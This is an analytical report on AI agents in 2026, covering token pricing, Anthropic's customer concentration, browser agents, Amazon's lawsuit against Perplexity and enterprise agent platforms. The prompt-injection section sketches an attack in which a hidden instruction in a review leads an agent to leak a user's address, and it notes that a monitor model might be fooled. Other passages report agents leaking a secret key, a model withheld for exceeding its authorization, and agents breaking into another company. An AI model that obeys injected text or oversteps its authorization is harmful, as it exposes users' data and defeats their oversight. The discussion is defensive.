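Anthropic's main pricing model, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", charges by the token and brought in about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Agents are good for a company that charges this way because the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far on every turn, including the output of all earlier tool calls. If the model opens a file on the first turn, it reads that file again on every later turn.

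Suppose a job starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds another 1,000. On turn *k* the model reads 2,000 + 1,000(*k* − 1) tokens. Over four turns it reads 14,000 tokens, which cost about 4 cents at the $3 per million that Anthropic charged for reading when it launched Claude Code. Over 40 turns it reads 860,000 tokens, which cost $2.58. Ten times as many turns therefore cost about 60 times as much, excluding the cost of anything the model writes. Vendors reduce the cost by offering a large discount on text the model has recently read, and Claude Code shortens long conversations by summarising them. A developer who goes from asking questions to delegating hour-long jobs can still multiply the bill without noticing.

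Subscribers instead pay a fixed price and the vendor limits how much they can use, so a heavy user costs the vendor money until they reach the limit. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has changed these limits before and may do so again, and that such changes can damage its reputation. It also says that customers have wanted more computing capacity than it had. When capacity is short, a vendor has a reason to prefer customers who pay by the token, although Anthropic does not say how it divides capacity between them and subscribers.

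A model with a lower price per token may cost more per job if it needs three attempts at something a more expensive model gets right the first time. Anthropic has started to advertise its models by cost per task. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's claim that customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, though the saving for a particular customer depends on the tasks.

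By autumn 2026 the vendors were competing on price as well as capability, and some customers could use openly available models instead. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some of these models were as good "without the price tag". He called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If a job becomes 40% cheaper, Anthropic needs customers to run about two-thirds more jobs to keep its revenue the same. So far they have run far more than that, but after a slower third quarter it is unclear whether this will continue.

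### A few very large customers

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had spent at least $1 million, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. Anthropic says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had spent at least $100,000.

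Even so, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is around $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue, and Anthropic did not name the five. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. If one of the five moved to a competitor, Anthropic could lose more revenue than it earns from thousands of its smaller accounts.

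Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900% in the prospectus, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, even counting those who left or cut back. Ordinary software companies consider 120% a good result. Anthropic excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers because, it says, a fixed price doesn't reflect increased use. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removes a group whose spending could hardly have grown ninefold. The figure also starts from a very low base, since many companies were only trying Claude out in 2025, and they are unlikely to multiply their spending by nine again.

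Spending within each customer is probably just as uneven, because the heaviest Claude Code users spend far more than colleagues who only use Claude to draft emails. A finance department that budgets by multiplying headcount by an average price will get the total wrong once a few developers start running several agents at once.

### Customers try to control the bill

Customers began to complain about their bills well before the prospectus came out. In June 2026 an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The figure may well be exaggerated, since the story is second-hand, the client is unnamed, and the amount would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that spring. Jellyfish's evidence is more reliable. Its chief scientist said that 2% of engineering costs was still small, but that most finance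 chiefs had not planned for a tenfold increase. Inc. Russia reports that venture-backed companies are driving most of the growth in token spending, and that most Fortune 500 companies have yet to see a noticeable benefit from AI.

In *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic announced reports in which Claude reads a sample of a team's conversations and sorts the work into categories. The reports show what each category cost and produced, and where the work got stuck, for example on a failed tool call. Anthropic tells customers not to use them to evaluate individual employees.

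The same announcement introduced shared budgets, which give a whole team one monthly limit. With individual limits, a developer who delegates a lot may run out in the first week while a colleague's allowance goes unused. According to Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують* (2026), the software suggests a budget based on recent use and alerts administrators when the team has spent 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% of it.

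These tools help a company avoid surprise charges, but they come from the vendor it pays. An administrator who sees in a report that a spending limit is holding somebody back can raise the limit from the same page. The reports also recommend recurring workflows that the rest of the organisation could adopt, which would normally increase the bill. Because the reports are based on what people did with Claude, a manager can't use them to judge whether a cheaper model would have done the job. To find out, the company would have to run the same tasks on both.

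### Why Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare

Press reports in autumn 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at either about $50 billion or about $70 billion. Both figures could have been given in good faith, because a growing company's run rate depends heavily on which month is annualized and whether sales that may not recur are counted. Neither figure is audited. Anthropic's third quarter implies $68 billion for a full year, so the lower figure would put OpenAI well behind and the higher one would put it slightly ahead.

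The two companies also count sales through partners differently. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) explains that the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or $80 of revenue. Its accounts list the fees as an expense, which suggests that it records the full $100. OpenAI reportedly counts only its own share of what Microsoft earns from selling its models. The profit is the same either way, but recording the full amount makes a company look bigger.

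The difference is large enough to change the ranking. Alba and colleagues report that fees to Anthropic's sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Subtracting that increase alone would lower Anthropic's revenue for the period by about a sixth, from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion. The same proportional cut would lower the $68 billion to around $57 billion, between the two figures for OpenAI. Both companies' totals also include much besides coding, and OpenAI's includes subscriptions from people who use ChatGPT only to chat.

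## Browser and computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. This lets it use programs that have no interface for other software, such as a restaurant's booking page or an old expenses system. A browser agent does this only on web pages. Far more people fill in web forms than write code, but the first of these agents struggled to keep users, and OpenAI merged or closed two of its own less than a year after launching them.

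### Booking a table

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at 7:30, and the harness has already opened the restaurant's booking page.

1. The harness sends the model the request and a screenshot. The model finds the box for the number of guests and requests a click at that point on the screen.
2. The harness clicks there and a menu opens. After a pause for the page to load, the harness takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
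3. The model selects "4", then sets the date and time in the same way, with a new screenshot after every click.
4. The page has no table at 7:30 but offers 7:15 and 8:00. The model either picks one or asks the user.
5. The model fills in the user's name and phone number. If the product requires approval for bookings, the agent stops here until the user has checked the details. It then clicks the final button and reads the confirmation in one last screenshot.

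The harness can also give the model the accessibility tree, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) mentions as an optional input alongside the screenshot. The tree is a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, so the model can select the button labelled "Book" instead of estimating its position. Vercel's agent-desktop, one of the projects that drew the most attention from developers in Niaura's *Developer Trends November 2026* (2026), reads the tree instead of using screenshots. This works well only if the page's elements are properly labelled. A floor plan that shows free tables as coloured dots might not appear in the tree at all.

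The loop can also run across two computers. In Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes this description from a court opinion. A court later decided an appeal on the basis of this arrangement.

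Operating a computer through screenshots takes time. The harness in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, waits three seconds after every action. Tasks in the earlier OSWorld 1.0 took a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. At three seconds a step, the agent would spend a minute and a half waiting, in addition to the time the model needs to read each screenshot and decide what to do. An agent can save time by requesting several actions per screenshot. When Claude Opus 4.8 was allowed to do this on OSWorld 2.0, it needed 103 turns per task instead of 190. However, an agent that sets the date and time in one batch won't notice until afterwards if the date menu failed to open.

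A computer-use agent can make errors at every step. The model may recognise the right part of the screen and still miss it by a few pixels, a problem that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes in an early smartphone agent. In a calendar, that could mean selecting Saturday instead of Friday. A pop-up may also appear between the screenshot and the click. The worst errors produce no error message. When a coding agent breaks something, a test often fails, but a restaurant's website will confirm a table for Saturday even if the user wanted Friday.

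### Launches and withdrawals

| Date | Launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use, for developers | Anthropic later sold agents for Chrome and for office work |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Merged into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| July 2025 | Perplexity's Comet | Still available in late 2026, and the subject of a lawsuit by Amazon |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Lost most of its weekly users within months |
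| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as its last day |
| April 2026 | Computer use in Codex | Moved into the ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026 |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Took over much of what Atlas did |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta's Muse | Amazon blocked it the same month |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI's Dots | Extended to cheaper plans on 2 December |

Operator could click through websites but could not analyse what it found there, while Deep Research could analyse material but could not click through websites. OpenAI combined the two to make ChatGPT agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. It ran on a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text browser and a command line, and could connect to services such as Gmail. OpenAI expected the agent to choose whichever tool suited the job, so even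 this early product used the screen for only part of its work.

Other products put the agent in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to shops and email. Comet and Atlas required people to switch browsers, while Claude for Chrome was an extension for the one they already had. Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser* (2025) reported that only customers on the Plus and Pro plans could use the agent in Atlas at first. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a February 2026 update reduced the agent's "laziness", so that it would persist with tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails.

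On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Atlas and gave users about 30 days to export their data (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Android Authority reported that OpenAI also announced a better built-in browser for the ChatGPT desktop app, with tabs and a password manager, and a ChatGPT side panel for Chrome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) therefore interpreted the closure as a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing, though it also noted that OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic.

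In the autumn, vendors tried again with personal agents, which handle a user's errands across many services. Meta's Muse can use email, calendars, payments and shops, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. OpenAI's Dots have their own computer in the cloud and run around the clock. OpenAI first offered them to business customers and to subscribers on Pro, which starts at $100 a month (CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In December it added the $20 Plus plan.

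### Where the agents stop and ask

ChatGPT agent launched with several human checkpoints. It asked permission before any action with consequences and prompted the user when a site required a login. The user could take over the browser or stop the task at any time. Some actions, such as sending email, required the user to supervise the agent in Watch Mode. OpenAI blocked riskier actions, such as bank transfers, altogether. The Decoder's list of these checkpoints comes from OpenAI's own description of how the product was meant to work, so it doesn't show how reliably the agent stopped.

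This is level 2 on the autonomy scale used for coding agents, with many actions exempt from approval. The agent can read pages and fill in forms alone, but a person approves any step that spends money or contacts someone else. These approval prompts are also easier to judge than most in a coding tool. A user who sees "table for four, Saturday, 8:00" can tell at once if the day is wrong.

Muse also asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, but Meta added a second model, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends online. For this traffic, Muse is closer to level 4, where an automated check can block the agent. The user's passwords are kept in secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them, according to the Meta statement in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Muse pays with a single-use card number, which limits what a thief could do with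 it.

If passwords are stored so that the model never sees them, nobody can trick it into revealing one. But storing them also removes a human checkpoint. When users had to log in themselves, the agent could not enter a new account without them, and now it can do so while they are asleep. Vendors have a strong reason to make this change, because an always-on agent would be of little use without it.

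OpenAI has also relaxed its confirmations. When it extended Dots to more customers in December 2026, it said that a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", although it would still check before important actions (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026)). This removes some pointless prompts, but the model has to judge how far an earlier permission extends. A user who approved one restaurant booking may not have meant to approve the next one, at a restaurant that charges a deposit. OpenAI's models don't always judge this correctly. The day before Dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on staying within its authorization. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

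### How many people use them

The best figures for an early browser agent come from a press report, The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*, which cites a person with knowledge of the project. That person said ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million a few months later. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. Four million was about 11% of the 35 million weekly users who paid, but 0.6% of all 680 million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

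This comes from one anonymous source, and a launch peak always includes people who try a new product once. Even so, a fall of more than three-quarters is a lot for a product that subscribers already had at no extra charge. Usage limits may have contributed. Plus subscribers got 40 messages a month, enough for an occasional errand but hardly enough to make delegating a habit.

A year later, OpenAI's figures looked much better, with millions of people using Codex and ChatGPT Work each week. But The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI's July 2026 user count did not measure how many agents those people ran. The count also did not show how many users had an agent operate a browser or desktop.

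Personal agents have download figures but few figures on regular use. Muse was the most popular free app in Apple's US store a week after launch, and CBS News reported millions of downloads. This doesn't show that Muse will keep its users, since ChatGPT agent also did best around its launch. OpenAI told reporters in December that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones (ITHome, 2026), so Dots now have a much larger potential audience than ChatGPT agent had.

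Vendors demonstrate shopping more eagerly than any other use, but few people seem to have adopted it. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that consumers mostly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 62% of American consumers expected to shop with an agent at least occasionally within two years. People are poor at predicting their own habits, and "occasionally" could mean one purchase.

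### Purpose, speed and errors

According to The Information's source, ChatGPT agent declined because people did not know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some users didn't know it existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and security contributed. OpenAI turned to more specialised agents, such as one for finding products. Unlike developers, who already have bugs for a coding agent to fix, ChatGPT subscribers have to think of a suitable task.

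Errands worth delegating to a computer-use agent are hard to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld 1.0 benchmark, so about one attempt in six ends in a failure that a user would have to sort out. A person could do most of the tasks in a couple of minutes, so even a successful agent saves very little time. Describing a dinner booking, waiting for the agent and checking the result may take longer than making the booking.

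OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It estimates that 69.6% of them take more than an hour. In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim using the company's policy, receipts in an email account, charges in a bank account and the employee's details from an old claim. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

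The researchers score the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The full-completion rate is more relevant to real work, because a half-correct expenses claim is worth less than half as much as a correct one when someone has to find out which half is wrong.

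According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents' main problems were losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their work. Clicking on things was a smaller problem. Each model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The agents also caused harmful side effects. One uploaded a project with a secret access key still in it, and another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio after noticing that only 398 MB was free.

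The cost was also high. Opus 4.8 used about $72 in computing per task, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. GPT-5.5 used about $25 per task, or just under $200 per completed one. A person paid $50 an hour could do the median task for $80. These were the models' most expensive settings, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores and costs describe mid-2026, not the newest products. They still help explain the slow start, since the models were even weaker in 2025 and the errands they could do reliably were mostly too short to be worth delegating.

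### Prompt injection

A browser agent reads pages written by strangers while it is logged in to its user's accounts, which makes it an attractive target for prompt injection. Someone could hide an instruction in a restaurant review for any AI that reads it to find the user's home address in their email and enter it under "special requests" on the booking form. If the agent obeys, the restaurant receives the address along with the booking.

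A confirmation before the final click would stop this attack if the user read the whole form. But an agent can leak information just by opening a web address that contains it, and a product that asked before opening every page would be too tedious to use. OpenAI also trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors the agents as they work. Meta requires Sentinel to approve everything Muse sends, which addresses the leak more directly, but an attacker may be able to fool Sentinel too.

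It is hard to tell how much this has hurt sales. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that letting the agent act on the web raised the overall risk, and The Decoder lists security among the reasons for the product's decline. But Muse reached the top of the App Store only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, so many consumers evidently weren't put off. The indirect effect is probably larger. Vendors cannot rule out prompt injection, so they ask for confirmations, require supervision and block some useful actions, which reduces the time an agent saves.

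Users also have to trust the vendor. On 27 November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action over Comet, claiming that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited even after they had switched off its access to their history (IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*). No court has ruled on the claim, and Perplexity had not responded in court by the end of the month.

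### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can't complete a task on a website that blocks it, however well it works. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not allow its AI products in Amazon's store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in the short text that browsers send to websites, a step that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart, both anti-hacking laws.

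Amazon and Perplexity disputed whether Perplexity's Comet assistant needed Amazon's permission, as well as the user's, to enter a user's Amazon account. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's argument that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to keep out of password-protected parts of the site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold on the day it was to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

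On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The federal law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which the judges took to mean a person and not a software tool. Comet's assistant takes its screenshots on the user's machine, and every message to Amazon goes through that machine, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the assistant might not pick the best price or product.

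The ruling concerned only what Amazon was likely to prove under the two anti-hacking laws. The judges left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. They also indicated that the result could differ for an agent with more independence, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. This matters for newer products because vendors are moving towards agents that don't need the user's machine, and the ruling protects those agents least. ChatGPT agent ran on a virtual computer, Muse also runs on one, and Dots work in the cloud.

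The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 10 September (Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026); MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge removed parts of the amended case but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026)). These devices may have been treated separately because the assistant communicates with Amazon differently on them, in which case the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not apply.

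Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse voluntarily, then blocked the assistant. Customers who try to shop there with Muse now see a warning that an unauthorized agent violates the store's conditions (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that Muse can't see the passwords, but this does not really answer the second objection, because Meta agrees that it stores them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

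Amazon has a commercial interest in whether outside agents can shop on its site. It sells its own shopping agents, and it loses some control over which products customers see when an outside agent does the shopping. One of Amazon's agents, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites, though Amazon says the agent identifies itself and brands can opt out.

Refusals by websites can't explain the early failures, however. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months of July 2025, and the March 2026 order against Comet never took effect. Refusals may matter more from now on, since a shopping agent that can't use Amazon, the largest online store, is much less useful, and other sites can copy Amazon's approach without going to court.

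### Computer use as a feature

A more favourable interpretation of this history is that people did not want a separate agent for clicking on websites, but may happily use one that comes with a product they already have. Atlas closed, but its abilities moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. ChatGPT Work can operate the user's computer in the background, as Anthropic's Claude Cowork can (MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026)). The agent can open a browser when it needs one, so someone who asks for a report no longer has to think of a task suited to computer use, or even know that the feature exists.

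OpenAI merged Codex into the desktop app, launched ChatGPT Work and began to withdraw Atlas on the same day, and within a week the number of weekly users had risen to 8 million. This timing is consistent with computer use having attracted users, but 董 also reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that day and soon afterwards temporarily lifted its five-hour usage limits for subscribers. A better model and more generous limits would have attracted users even without computer use.

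It is also unclear how often the agents in these products use the screen. Even on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark designed around graphical software, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to other programs. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the screen, at roughly 37% each. Later systems combine the two by design. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives its agent shell commands alongside the mouse and keyboard. Commands avoid screenshots, pauses and the risk of a missed click, so a well-designed agent should use the screen mainly when it has no alternative. The successful products seem to have kept computer use for those cases, such as a booking page that offers no other way to reserve a table.

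## Enterprise agent platforms

An enterprise agent platform is software a company uses to build, run and monitor its agents and set their permissions. A company whose agents answer customers or process invoices has to decide which records each agent may open, how much money it may move, and which employee deals with the cases it can't handle. Salesforce sells a platform called Agentforce, and Microsoft sells several overlapping products, most of them under the Copilot name. Google's Gemini Enterprise, ServiceNow and OpenAI's Frontier compete with them.

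### What the platform adds to the model

A model has no information about a particular company until someone connects it to the company's data. Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot, an always-on agent for office work, makes this connection when an employee sets it up. The employee gives the agent a name and a goal, and the agent then reads the past 30 days of email, meetings, chats and files that the employee has permission to open (Mynavi News, *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？*, 2026). It sends and changes nothing at this stage. Microsoft's customers add 90 billion emails a week to its systems (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026), so the product also needs a layer, which Microsoft calls Work IQ, to pick out what matters for a task. Agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use older programs that offer no connection by clicking through the screen.

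Each Autopilot has its own identity, separate from the employee's. If the agent borrowed the employee's login, nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had sent an email, and a company that wanted to stop the agent would have to lock out the employee as well. With a separate identity, administrators can narrow the agent's access or cut it off, and security staff can trace its actions. The company also names a person who is responsible for each agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make would have companies do this for every important use of AI. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," she told ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*

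Permissions determine which records and tools an agent can use, and fixed rules determine when. The platform can enforce both outside the model, much as Claude Code enforces a deny rule whatever the conversation contains. ITPro gives the example of an invoice agent that could settle a small discrepancy within a tolerance the finance team has chosen, but send an unusual case to a person. The same agent might be good at finding discrepancies but still be a poor choice for changing a supplier's payment details.

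The platform also logs what the agent does so that staff can later reconstruct what happened. This gets difficult once an agent works across several systems. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a survey in which 11 of 25 technology and security leaders admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct an agent's actions. When the agent reaches a case it isn't allowed to decide, the platform passes the case to an employee. A useful hand-over includes the records the agent used and the action it proposes, because an employee who gets only a yes-or-no question has to repeat the investigation or guess.

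Large companies often have agents from several vendors, and employees may install others without telling anyone. Microsoft sells Agent 365 to manage them all. It keeps a register of agents, connects to Microsoft's identity, security and compliance tools, and can detect and block unauthorised agents, including rival products such as Claude Code (Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Shifts to Agent Governance* (2026)).

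### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without human approval.

1. The customer has already logged in, so the platform can limit the agent to that customer's orders. It sends the model the complaint, the refund policy and a list of tools.
2. The model requests the order. The platform checks the agent's permissions and returns the item, the price and the delivery date.
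3. The model finds that the policy covers the kettle, and requests a refund of $60 to the card the customer paid with.
4. The platform compares the request with the shop's fixed rules. The amount is under $100, the card matches the order and the shop has not refunded it before, so the payment goes through.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer. The platform logs the messages, the tool calls and the rule that allowed the payment.

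No shop employee is involved. If the customer had bought a $600 coffee machine, the platform would have stopped at step 4 and sent an employee the complaint, the order and the proposed refund. This is a human checkpoint, because the money doesn't move until the employee approves. The shop would probably also want an employee to review the case if the customer asked for a person, the policy didn't cover the complaint, or the same customer had reported five broken kettles that month. An employee's approval might not be enough if the customer wanted the money sent to a different account. ITPro suggests that companies check changes to a supplier's bank details through a separate process that the agent doesn't control, and the same precaution makes sense for refunds.

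The refund agent is therefore at level 4 on the autonomy scale when it refunds a kettle, where an automated check can block it, and at level 2 when it refunds a coffee machine. A company that calls its refund agent "autonomous" or "human-approved" is describing only one of these cases.

The rules in step 4 check only the amount and the card, so the model has to judge from what the customer writes whether the kettle was broken. Someone who finds a story that works can use it on several accounts and collect $60 each time, with every payment inside the limit. A cap on the agent's total refunds per day would reduce the loss, but to stop the fraud altogether, somebody has to notice the pattern in the logs.

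The agent can also pay twice by accident. Suppose the payment service accepts the refund, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent's last record of the job is "awaiting confirmation", so it tries again when the connection returns, and the customer gets $120. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes the same problem with a hospital agent that orders medical supplies. The usual remedy is to give each transaction its own number, so that the payment service can recognise and ignore a repeat request. This works only if the service keeps the numbers long enough. The platform should also check that the original approval still holds, since an employee may have dealt with the case by telephone in the meantime.

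An outage of about 24 hours cut off email and other Microsoft 365 services on 12 and 13 November 2026, a few days before Autopilot began to roll out. Microsoft attributed it to a software fault and said no AI agent was involved. The city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment counters closed through the following weekend while staff checked them one by one, although Microsoft had already begun restoring service. A company with agents would need to make similar checks before letting them spend money again. It would also need an off switch that works during an outage, so the switch can't depend on the same login service as the agents.

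### Microsoft's prices

Microsoft divides Copilot's work by how much the employee hands over. Chat answers questions and drafts text, Cowork carries out multi-step jobs, and Autopilot pursues a goal for days or weeks. Mynavi News reports that if an employee put Autopilot in charge of evaluating suppliers, it would draw up a schedule, work back from the deadline, prepare the meetings and ask colleagues about their progress. The employee can tell Autopilot to ask for confirmation before important actions.

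Few companies can try Autopilot yet, so judgments of it rest mostly on Microsoft's description. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported in September that Autopilot should enter a private preview at the end of that month. On 17 November Microsoft began offering it through its early-access programme, Frontier (unrelated to OpenAI's platform of the same name), at first only to some customers in the United States. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features in Microsoft's announcements that week, of which 76 were generally available, most of them for its Azure cloud and not for office software.

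The standard Copilot licence costs $30 per user per month, and Microsoft charges separately for Autopilot based on how much the agent does (Quickenden, 2026, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*). It measures usage in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each (ChannelNews, *Microsoft accélère le basculement de Copilot vers la facturation à l'usage*). The figures below are Microsoft's estimates of the credits one Autopilot uses in a month of 20 working days.

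| Use of Autopilot | Credits a month | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Light, such as sorting email | 5,000–10,000 | $50–100 |
| Medium, such as drafting replies and following up on progress | 15,000–25,000 | $150–250 |
| Heavy, with several jobs running all day | Over 40,000 | Over $400 |

Medium use therefore costs five to eight times as much as the licence. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, the agent has to save three to five hours a month, after subtracting time spent checking its work, to pay for itself. Microsoft has not set final prices, so these figures may change.

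The agent's account, mailbox and storage cost 100 credits a month, or $1, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026). Nearly all the cost comes from the tasks the agent performs. Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, had Copilot research a conference speech, prepare the slides and build a 3D demonstration, which used about 10,000 credits, or $100.

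Administrators can cap what each user spends. When an Autopilot reaches its cap, it stops all work, including monitoring. An employee who relies on it to spot urgent email might not find out that it has stopped until something goes wrong. The company therefore has to choose between uncapped spending and an agent that may stop working in the last week of the month.

Microsoft sells large companies a bundle called E7 for $99 a month per user. It includes the office programs, Copilot, a set of identity tools and Agent 365, which costs $15 on its own. In November Microsoft offered $7,500 in credits to companies that buy at least 300 E7 licences on a new subscription through a reseller. At list price, 300 licences cost $356,400 a year. The credits are enough for a trial but not for general use. They would run 25 lightly used Autopilots for the six months the customer has to spend them, or 300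 Autopilots for about two weeks.

### Microsoft's user counts

Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026. At $30 a month each, they would bring in nearly $11 billion a year, though many large customers presumably pay less. Seats are licences, so the count includes any employees who have one but never open Copilot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter. ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* notes that he did not give the number of daily users. It also reports that E7 users now number in the millions.

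Microsoft also counts agents, and its Agent 365 register held more than 50 million by October, up 30% in three months, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. An earlier figure from inside Microsoft suggests that many registered agents do very little. In the spring the company said it could see more than 500,000 agents in its own offices, and that they produced more than 65,000 responses to employees a day, or about one per agent every eight days. Some of the agents may do work that involves no response, and a few busy ones probably account for most of the total. But an entry in the register doesn't mean that an agent has taken over somebody's job, or even a regular task.

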